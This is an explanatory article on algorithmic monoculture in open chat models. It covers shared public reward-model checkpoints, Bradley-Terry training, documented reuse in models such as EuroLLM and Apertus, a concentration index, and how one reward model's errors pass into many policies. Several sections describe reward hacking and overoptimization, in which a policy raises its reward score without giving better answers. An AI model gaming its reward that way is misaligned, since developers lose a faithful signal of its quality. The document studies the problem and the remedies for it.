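# Algorithmic monoculture and shared reward models: correlated failure across open chat models

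## Reward models and algorithmic monoculture

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer by estimating how much people would like it. Developers of chat models use these scores in place of human raters, who cannot read every answer that a training run produces. Some organisations publish the weights of their reward models for anyone to download, and some makers of open chat models (those whose own weights are public) use one of these reward models instead of building their own.

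Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms with common parts. Research on it deals mostly with hiring and lending, where the worry is that one algorithm's mistakes will shut the same person out everywhere. For open chat models, the worry is that a shared reward checkpoint will make them fail on the same prompts.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

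Training starts from preference pairs. A rater, either a person or another AI model, sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better answer. The usual way to turn many such choices into a scorer is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of a score, this becomes the form that Lambert (2025) derives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training:

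$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

- $x$ is the prompt.
- $y_c$ is the answer that the rater chose.
- $y_r$ is the answer that the rater rejected.
- $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$.
- $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, which training adjusts.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
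- $P$ is the probability, according to the model, that a rater prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$.

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of $P$. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

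Developers usually start from an existing language model, called the base model, and add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a typical case. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trained it on human preference pairs for one pass through the data, because longer training gave no better results. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes scalar reward models built the same way on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as well as a newer "generative" kind that writes a critique of the answer and then derives a score from it. Lambert treats the scalar Bradley-Terry kind as the most common.

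The formula depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, one can therefore add any constant to all the scores on a given prompt, and a different constant on the next prompt, without changing how well the model fits its data. So training determines which of two answers to the same question ranks higher, but not whether an answer that scores 5 on one question is better than an answer that scores 3 on another.

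### Three ways a checkpoint shapes a chat model

The most direct use is as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model under training, called the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy's weights toward answers that score higher. Eisenstein and colleagues give the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sft}})$$

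Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the same model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but any new information about what makes an answer good must come from $r$.

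The same reward model can be used to train different policies. In an experiment in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same public checkpoint, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied the reward for Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which come from different companies and were trained on different prompts. The experiment compared two optimisers and did not address monoculture, but it is a clear case of one reward model steering two otherwise unrelated models.

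Developers can also score answers once, before training. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of Apertus, a family of open models, downloaded a successor of that checkpoint, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, used it to score a stored set of answers, and then trained on the resulting rewards and rankings. They did this only for prompts they considered uncontroversial, because they judged that existing reward models capture correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness well enough for those prompts.

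A reward model checkpoint can also rank answers to build preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO widens the gap between the probabilities that the policy gives to the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. It needs no separate reward model inside the training loop, but the chosen answer in each pair still has to be picked. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) studies how best to construct such pairs from the policy's own answers, and *OpenReward* (2025) reports DPO training on pairs that its own reward model selected from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several answers each. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes PairRM, another reward model, as effective for curating pairs over repeated rounds of DPO. The paper's experiments also use PairRM in place of GPT-4 to judge the finished summaries, so the same reward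 model can be used both to select training pairs and to evaluate results.

A developer who downloads a dataset ranked by a reward model inherits that model's judgements without ever running it. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) shows how these judgements can pass from one reward model to another. Its sources included subsets of Magpie, a synthetic collection in which ArmoRM, an earlier public reward model, had scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The Skywork developers noticed a discrepancy in the scores for data from larger models, attributed it to a probable rating bias in ArmoRM, and adjusted the scores before selecting pairs. This appears to have changed which pairs they picked but not ArmoRM's order within each pair. They then used the data to train new reward models, which other developers could download.

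Not all preference data is produced with a reward model. Lambert observes that a frontier language model rated the answers in most popular DPO datasets, and that in two recent cases the developers simply took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model. Developers also change their methods between releases. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Apertus developers turned to DPO for the next version, and during the online stage they set aside some of their computers for a judge that annotated answers during training.

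The last of the three uses is filtering training data. *Magpie* (2024), which introduced the collection just mentioned, offers ready-made subsets of 300,000 conversations, some of which keep only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. The stated purpose is to remove poor answers such as repetitions and refusals. In a related procedure, rejection sampling, the current policy generates many answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert mentions) and is then fine-tuned on those the reward model scores highest, as if they were human-written demonstrations.

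The rule for keeping answers affects which prompts stay in the training set. Lambert gives a toy example with five prompts and four answers to each. If the developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, every prompt stays in. If the developer keeps the five best answers overall, the third prompt contributes two answers and the fifth contributes none. The second rule can drop a prompt because it compares scores across prompts, a comparison that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined, since each prompt's scores can shift by an arbitrary constant. Some of Magpie's subsets instead use a threshold on the difference between two rewards, and the constant cancels when both rewards are for the same prompt.

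Developers can also use a reward model checkpoint after training the chat model. In best-of-*n*, the chat model writes *n* answers to a user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This affects which answer the user sees without changing the chat model's weights.

### From crops to hiring algorithms

The word monoculture comes from farming. If a region plants only one crop, a single pest or disease can ruin the whole harvest, whereas a region with several crops will probably lose only some of them. Writers on computer security applied the comparison to software, since an attack that works on one machine works on most machines if they run the same programs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a 2009 article by Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider for this use. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and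 Frank Pasquale later extended the comparison to finance. They likened credit-scoring methods to a farm technology with one unforeseen weakness, because the methods had converged and then failed together when the economy declined.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) formalized the idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, defining monoculture narrowly as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms rank the same job candidates and hire in random order. Each firm can use either its own private judgement or a common algorithm that is more accurate. They proved that sharing the algorithm can lower the average quality of hires in ordinary conditions, even though each firm acts rationally, whereas the crop analogy suggests that a shared algorithm does harm only when a shock arrives.

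Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the harm to applicants rather than employers. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person, and they call the tendency toward such results outcome homogenization. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, list related terms for much the same worry, including "algorithmic blackballing", from Ifeoma Ajunwa, and "systemic exclusion", from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman.

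Employers often want the same qualities and share the same prejudices, so they agreed about applicants long before they had software, but only partly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a reasonable chance of better treatment at the next. A common screening tool could remove that variation. By 2021, about 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, already relied on a single vendor, HireVue.

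Vendors can adapt their products to each client, so two employers with the same vendor may not run exactly the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues therefore widened the definition of monoculture to include systems built in similar ways, for example with the same training data or foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks). The component-sharing hypothesis is that if "deployed algorithmic systems share components, outcome homogenization will increase". Their own experiments supported this more consistently for shared data than for shared foundation models.

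The hypothesis is worth taking seriously even when the shared component is a good one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) connects the monoculture literature with research on model multiplicity, which has found that many tasks admit a range of equally accurate models that disagree about particular individuals. If that is right, the choice among these models is partly arbitrary for any one person. When decision-makers all choose the same model, the same people lose out each time, whereas separate choices would lead to different people losing out.

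Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing an algorithm leaves more people without a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left jobless, whichever algorithm the firms use. In their smallest example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. A given candidate has a one-third chance of missing out whether the firms share one ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use two separate rankings (12 of the 36 possible combinations).

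### Employers and chat-model developers

The hiring case carries over to reward models fairly directly.

| Hiring | Open chat models |
|---|---|
| Employers | Developers of chat models |
| Vendor of a screening algorithm | Publisher of a reward checkpoint |
| Screening algorithm | Reward checkpoint |
| Applicants and their résumés | Users and their prompts |
| Rejection | A bad answer |
| An applicant whom every employer rejects | A prompt that every chat model handles badly |
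| Data or a foundation model common to several screening algorithms | Preference data or a base model common to several reward models |

Developers who train with the same reward model checkpoint meet Kleinberg and Raghavan's narrow definition of monoculture, but only in how they score answers. The chat models they release may differ in base model, prompts and the rest of their training, so they are a monoculture only in the wider sense of sharing one component of their history. The component-sharing hypothesis predicts that chat models trained with the same reward checkpoint will fail on the same prompts more often than those trained with different ones. The last row of the table extends this prediction to developers who pick different checkpoints, because two reward models may be built on the same Llama model or trained on pairs that ArmoRM ranked.

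A shared failure is not enough to show that models share a component. Bommasani and colleagues note that every law firm is right to reject a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. Similarly, some prompts are too hard for any current chat model.

The analogy is loose in two main places. A screening algorithm reads the résumé and decides the case. A reward checkpoint acts through training: it has normally finished its work before the user arrives, and the chat model that it helped to shape writes the answer. (Best-of-*n* is the exception, since there the checkpoint scores the answers to the user's own prompt.)

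The other difference is that chat models have no fixed number of good answers to give out. An employer with one vacancy must reject all but one applicant, which is why Hedden and Raghavan's count comes out equal. Giving one user a good answer doesn't stop another from getting one, so the chat models can all succeed or all fail on a prompt. Hedden and Raghavan's own example of a setting without rationing is film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. They accept that strict monoculture would probably exclude more people there than polyculture, in which decision-makers use different algorithms, but they expect competition between the awards shows to reduce the effect.

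## How concentrated the reuse of public reward models is

The worry about monoculture matters only if many chat models depend on the same few reward checkpoints. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many do. Some developers name the checkpoint they used in their technical reports, which shows that reuse happens but not how common it is.

### Documented cases

Five such reports are *SmolLM2* (2025), *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), *Apertus* and *Rufus-Air*, by Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026).

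| Chat model | Public reward checkpoint | What the developers used it for |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | ArmoRM | Filtering synthetic conversations |
| EuroLLM-9B | ArmoRM | Removing answers with low scores |
| EuroLLM-22B | Skywork-Gemma2-27B | Choosing the best of several models' answers |
| Apertus | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring stored answers for preference training |
| Rufus-Air | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scoring answers during reinforcement learning |

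Only the Rufus-Air developers used the checkpoint as a live reward. The others used it to decide which answers the chat model would learn from, or how much each was worth. The developers of SmolLM2, a small open model, had a large Llama model write a million three-turn conversations and then filtered them partly by ArmoRM's scores.

The EuroLLM-9B developers removed answers that ArmoRM scored below 0.08, unless a hard-to-read prompt had skewed the score. A single cut-off for all prompts makes more sense with ArmoRM than with a Bradley-Terry scorer, because ArmoRM was fitted to absolute ratings. EuroLLM is multilingual, so its developers also compared ArmoRM's scores on English examples with its scores on translations. They found a correlation above 0.7 and considered ArmoRM robust. Their conclusion seems a little generous, since at 0.7 the English scores account for only about half the variance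 in the translated ones.

For EuroLLM-22B, the same project took prompts from public datasets, had several open models write new answers, and kept the answer the Skywork model scored highest. The developers then added other collections to reach about 10.6 million examples, so only some of the answers were selected by Skywork score.

They also released the resulting dataset, EuroBlocks, and other developers have since used it. According to *Apertus 1.5*, the fine-tuning mixture for that model contains about 286,000 examples from the multilingual part of EuroBlocks, roughly 8% of its text examples. Some of the answers in those examples were probably included because of their Skywork scores.

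### An index of concentration

If someone did take a census, a single number could summarize it. The concentration index adds up the squared shares of chat models trained with each reward checkpoint:

$$C = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the fraction of chat models that developers trained with checkpoint $i$. Suppose there are 20 chat models, and developers trained 12 of them with one checkpoint, 4 with a second and 4 with a third. (These numbers are invented.) The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

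$$C = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44$$

The index is 1 if every chat model depends on one checkpoint, and close to 0 if there are many chat models and each has its own. It is also the probability that two chat models picked at random, with replacement, depend on the same checkpoint, which here is 44%. Economists call the same sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

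The result depends heavily on which chat models are counted. Suppose only 10 of the 20 developers use a public checkpoint, in the same proportions as before (6, 2 and 2), and the other 10 each build a private reward model. The index for all 20 falls to 0.135, but among the 10 that use public checkpoints it is still 0.44. A sample made up only of reports that mention a public reward model will therefore overstate how concentrated the whole field is, and the five cases above have this bias.

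The index also gives an obscure chat model the same weight as one with millions of users. Equal weighting is right for measuring how many models fail together, but weighting models by their share of users would be better for estimating how many people a shared failure would affect.

### Why download counts are not enough

Download counts are public, but they do not give a value for any $s_i$. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a comparison of reward models on social bias, identifies Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as the most-downloaded dedicated reward model in its pool, which suggests wide interest in it.

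Researchers who download a reward model to test it for bias, or to compare it with a newer one, add to its download count without necessarily training a chat model. A developer might also download a checkpoint once and use it for a dozen chat models, while another downloads it again for every experiment. Some reuse isn't counted, because a developer who trains on the EuroBlocks dataset takes on some of a Skywork model's choices without downloading the model itself. Download counts can therefore be too high or too low, so they give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of chat models.

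### What two reward models can have in common

The index treats any two checkpoints as unrelated, which is often wrong. Reward models can share the checkpoint itself, the preference data, the base model, or the benchmark developers use to choose among them.

A reward model with its own name may be a modified version of another. *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that the developers of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B started from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and gave it a new output layer that estimates several qualities of an answer and its own uncertainty. ArmoRM was also built from an earlier model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, reports that its developers took the network of a Bradley-Terry reward model and trained only the last linear layer in the stage that teaches it to rate separate qualities. In the invented example, if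 the second checkpoint were a modified copy of the first, their combined share would be 0.8 and the index would rise from 0.44 to 0.68.

Developers can train different reward models on the same preference data. *Skywork-Reward* trained two, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, on one set of about 80,000 preference pairs. Other developers also use overlapping data. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from a different company, has training data with the same origins. An error in those pairs, such as a bias toward longer answers, could pass into every reward model trained on them. ArmoRM ranked some of the pairs, so part of the Skywork data also reflects ArmoRM's preferences.

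**The base model.** Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied ten leading open reward models from the January 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They picked the ten to cover a range of developers and sizes. Even so, the developers of six had started from a Llama 3 model and those of the other four from Gemma 2. Applying the index to the reward models themselves shows how much the layer matters:

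- Counted by checkpoint, the ten have an index of 0.10.
- Counted by developer, they have an index of 0.24, because two developers made three each and another made two.
- Counted by family of base model, they have an index of 0.52.

These figures describe a list of reward models and don't show how many chat models each one trained. But anyone who picked two from the list, hoping they would be independent, would have had roughly an even chance of getting two from the same base model family. The shared base matters because some of its value biases remain after preference training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that Llama-based reward models favoured words about personal achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about love and friendship, even when the preference data and training procedure were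 identical.

RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often it scores the better one higher. ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 each led its leaderboard on release. The Apertus developers mentioned high benchmark rank when they described their choice of a later Skywork model. Reward models chosen by the same benchmark can all have weaknesses that it fails to detect, even though a benchmark doesn't transmit errors the way shared weights or data do.

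Some evidence suggests that such weaknesses are large. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports scores on seven benchmarks, measured by the developers of the second Skywork series. The first-generation Gemma 27B model scores 93.8 on RewardBench, against 85.2 for the smallest model of the new series, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the older model scores 70.5 and the newer one 70.9, so a developer who consulted only RewardBench would have wrongly concluded that the older model was clearly better overall.

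Even a broad test of accuracy may be a poor way to choose a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which policies were trained with successive checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter judge. The checkpoint most accurate on fixed comparisons did not necessarily produce the best policy.

### The situation in 2026

Public scalar reward models now have a smaller part in training than they did in 2024, for two reasons. One is the spread of automatically checked rewards. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, without using a model of human preferences. Apertus 1.5's developers used about 349,000 prompts with such rewards in its reinforcement learning stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an open model from NVIDIA, describes reinforcement learning with checked rewards as the model's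 primary training stage, with training on human preferences in a separate, later stage.

Chang and colleagues say they ordered the stages of Rufus-Air to reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to raise its score without giving better answers. They put most of the hard-to-fool rewards first and the Skywork reward model in the last of eight stages, to limit how long the policy could exploit it. That last stage still raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

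Developers still need a source of preferences for open-ended answers, because no program can check which of two short stories is better. Several now get those preferences from a general language model acting as a judge, which is the other reason for the decline of public scalar reward models. The Apertus developers switched from a reward model to judges between their two releases. They used a Skywork reward model for the first. For Apertus 1.5, they used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to score stored answers and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B to score answers during online training. In the online stage, the 8-billion-parameter model writes 12 answers to each prompt, the judge scores them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected answers of a training pair.

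The judge has considerable influence on the trained model. For the 70-billion-parameter version, preference training raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, from 25.9 to 59.4 and the average answer length from 253 to 495 tokens. The judge can matter even on tasks that a program could check. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, the smaller version reached 86.1 after training with the judge alone and 85.8 after training with program-checked rewards alone.

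Other developers have made similar choices. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to score answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The developers kept a helpfulness example only if its best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. NVIDIA instead trained Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 into a generative reward model, partly on human preferences, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the developers of a later model followed the same set-up and used the same preference dataset.

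Qwen models from Alibaba served as the judge or as the base of the reward model for Apertus 1.5, Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron-Cascade 2, and Rufus-Air, whose Skywork reward model is built on Qwen3. These are different checkpoints, and a handful of reports are too few to establish Qwen's share of the market. But the move away from public scalar reward models has clearly not eliminated shared components.

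In the invented example, a common judge could bring the concentration back. The index fell to 0.135 when 10 of the 20 developers replaced public checkpoints with private reward models. If those 10 all adopted the same judge instead, its share would be 0.5 and the index would be 0.36, most of the way back to 0.44. Developers can give one judge different instructions, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did when they had gpt-oss-120b rate answers to safety prompts for safety and most other answers for helpfulness. This may make the judge's errors somewhat less uniform, but the same weights still produce every judgement. Developers who use judges also still share benchmarks. The Apertus developers compared judges on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and NVIDIA's developers tracked the progress of their generative reward model on the last two.

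Uneven disclosure is the main obstacle to a census of reward model reuse. The reports on Apertus 1.5, LLM-jp-4, Rufus-Air and Nemotron-Cascade 2 name the source of preferences, but *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of open Arabic-centred models, describes the judge only as "a frontier LLM". Missing details also make similarities between models harder to explain. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different chat models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, but could not establish why, because many developers keep their training details private.

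The concentration index for real chat models is therefore unknown at every layer. Researchers can still test some predictions without it, for example by training two chat models with the same reward checkpoint and checking whether they fail on the same prompts, however rare that arrangement is in practice. But they need the index to estimate how many chat models one faulty checkpoint would affect, or how much of the current similarity between open models comes from shared reward models. Claims about either have to stay conditional until more developers say which reward model or judge they used, and at which stage.

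## How one reward model's errors enter many chat models

Even without a census, one can estimate how a faulty reward model affects the chat models trained with it. Suppose it scores one kind of bad answer too highly, such as a confident reply to a question with no known answer, and two developers download it to train different base models. One can use the training objective to predict how strongly each model will learn to give such answers, and experiments give some idea of how closely real training follows that prediction.

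### The same factor for every base model

For a single prompt, and with β in place of λ, the reinforcement learning objective given earlier is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give answer $y$, and the second sum is the KL divergence written out in full. To find the policy that maximizes $J$, define a new distribution:

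$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

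The rescaling constant $Z$ differs from one base model to another, but it cancels when we compare two answers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The base model determines only the starting odds between two answers. If two developers train a Llama model and a Qwen model with the same reward and the same β, training multiplies the odds between any two answers by the same factor in both models. The arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores cancels out of this factor.

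The exponential also turns an error in the score into a separate factor. If the reward model adds an error of $\epsilon$ to $a$'s correct score and scores $b$ correctly, the odds of $a$ over $b$ are $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$ times what they would be with correct scores. This factor is the same for both chat models, however good or bad they were at the start.

### A worked example

Suppose the reward model scores a flawed answer 2 points too high, β is 0.5, and all the answers would otherwise have equal scores. The odds of the flawed answer rise by a factor of $e^{2/0.5} = e^4$, or about 54.6. For a model that gave the flawed answer 2% of the time, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 1.114, which is a probability of about 53%. A model that started at 10% ends at about 86%.

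The common factor therefore makes the two models much more likely to fail together, though not equally likely to fail. If each model answers the prompt once, the chance that both give the flawed answer rises from 0.2% before training to about 45% afterwards.

Reward models use different scales, so the seriousness of a 2-point error depends on the model. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model from OpenAssistant whose scores on a large set of dialogues ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Other features being equal, harmless text scored 2.09 points above harmful text. Overscoring an answer by 2 points on that scale would be a serious error, about as large as the model's whole bonus for harmlessness. Smaller errors still matter. The same model gave eloquent text an extra 0.81 points, and if an answer didn't deserve that bonus, its odds would rise about fivefold at a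 β of 0.5.

Revel and colleagues also found that in 26% of pairs, the model scored the answer humans had rejected above the one they had chosen. Not all of these are clear mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got "wrong" both before and after training on this dataset, which suggests that many of those labels were doubtful.

### Best-of-*n*

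Best-of-*n* needs a different calculation because the system picks one of several finished answers. If the reward model always prefers an answer with a certain flaw, the user receives a flawed answer unless all *n* samples are free of the flaw. With 16 samples, a model that produces the flaw 2% of the time will return it with probability $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or about 28%. If the model produces it 10% of the time, the probability is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%.

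Here, an overscore of a tenth of a point does as much harm as one of 2 points if it is enough to put the flawed answer first. The odds of a flaw also rise by different factors in different models, about 19-fold for the first and 40-fold for the second. But no probability can rise more than 16-fold, so a very rare flaw stays rare.

| Flawed answers before | After reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | After reinforcement learning, β = 1 | With best-of-16 |
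|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.0007% | 0.0016% |
| 2% | 53% | 13% | 28% |
| 10% | 86% | 45% | 81% |

### Ranked preference pairs

A developer who trains on ranked pairs gets less information from the reward model than one who uses its scores during reinforcement learning, because a pair records which answer scored higher but not by how much. If a flawed answer should have lost by 3 points, overscoring it by 2 has no effect, and overscoring it by 4 has the same effect as overscoring it by 10, because both reverse the order.

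DPO's loss on a pair has the Bradley-Terry form, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the score, and it keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens. If the reward model always ranks the flawed answer first, no finite odds factor minimizes the loss. How much DPO raises the odds of the flawed answer then depends on $\beta$, how long training lasts and how often the flaw appears in the pairs.

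In the online stage of Apertus 1.5, the chosen answer is the highest-scoring of 12. If the judge always preferred the flawed answer, it would be the chosen one in about 22% of pairs for a model that initially gives it 2% of the time, and in about 72% for a model that initially gives it 10% of the time.

In online reinforcement learning, two policies generate different answers for the reward model to score, so they are exposed to different samples of its errors. Two developers who download the same ranked dataset get the same mistaken comparisons on the same prompts, regardless of what their own policies tend to produce. Other models may have written the answers in that dataset, so it can contain flaws that neither policy would have produced.

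One advantage of stored pairs is that they contain a fixed number of errors, whereas a policy in online training can keep finding new answers that the reward model overscores. Training too hard on stored pairs still lowers quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tracked DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. As models moved further from the starting model, quality rose at first and later fell, the same kind of curve that earlier work had found for reinforcement learning.

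### What happens when training pushes too hard

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, called overoptimization, in training against a fixed reward model. The policy's score almost always rises, but its quality as humans would judge it improves only for a while and then often gets worse. By then, the policy is gaining points from the reward model's mistakes.

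The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and watched the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

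$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The positive constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. The first formula peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the second at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Beyond those points, more optimization makes the answers worse. Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced this decline.

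*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes an experiment that trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Repeating the experiment with a much larger proxy gave a similar result. This fits the idea that a reward model's faults determine the amount of overoptimization, whatever policy is being trained. The evidence is limited, though, because both policies came from the GPT-3 family and equal average gaps could come from quite different mistakes.

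The problem also affects newer models and generative reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* describes a policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that had been trained for the task and could reason before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge had a lower peak but was rated higher at that step, at 542. When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, the trained judge kept its advantage throughout.

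The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used Pythia-410M as the policy and reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model again stood in for the human raters. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They set β at only 0.0001, repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and measured results on 2,000 held-out instructions.

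The gold score fell below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each new reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far gave the best results. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and his colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that the benefit of splitting a fixed amount of optimization into $k$ rounds grows only with $\log k$.

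A developer who downloads a frozen reward model doesn't get this protection, because it depends on collecting new preferences on the current policy's own answers, which the model's publisher has never seen. A newer release from the publisher may fix some errors, but probably not the ones this policy has learned to exploit. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, argue that the standard retraining procedure can itself collapse because it ignores how the policy, by generating the data, influences the next reward model.

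### What weakens transmission

The formula for the common odds factor assumes that training runs to its optimum. With the settings Wolf and his colleagues used, an overscore of 2 points would imply a factor of $e^{20{,}000}$, which no real training run comes close to reaching. When β is this small, how much of the reward model's error reaches the chat model depends mostly on when the developer stops training. Gao and colleagues found that even a larger penalty acted much like early stopping, because it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

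Doubling β to 1 in the worked example reduces the factor from 54.6 to 7.4, as shown in the table above. Halving all rewards has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β, so developers can make this change unintentionally. Differences in β and stopping time change how far each policy moves, but the reward model still pushes all of them toward the same flawed answers.

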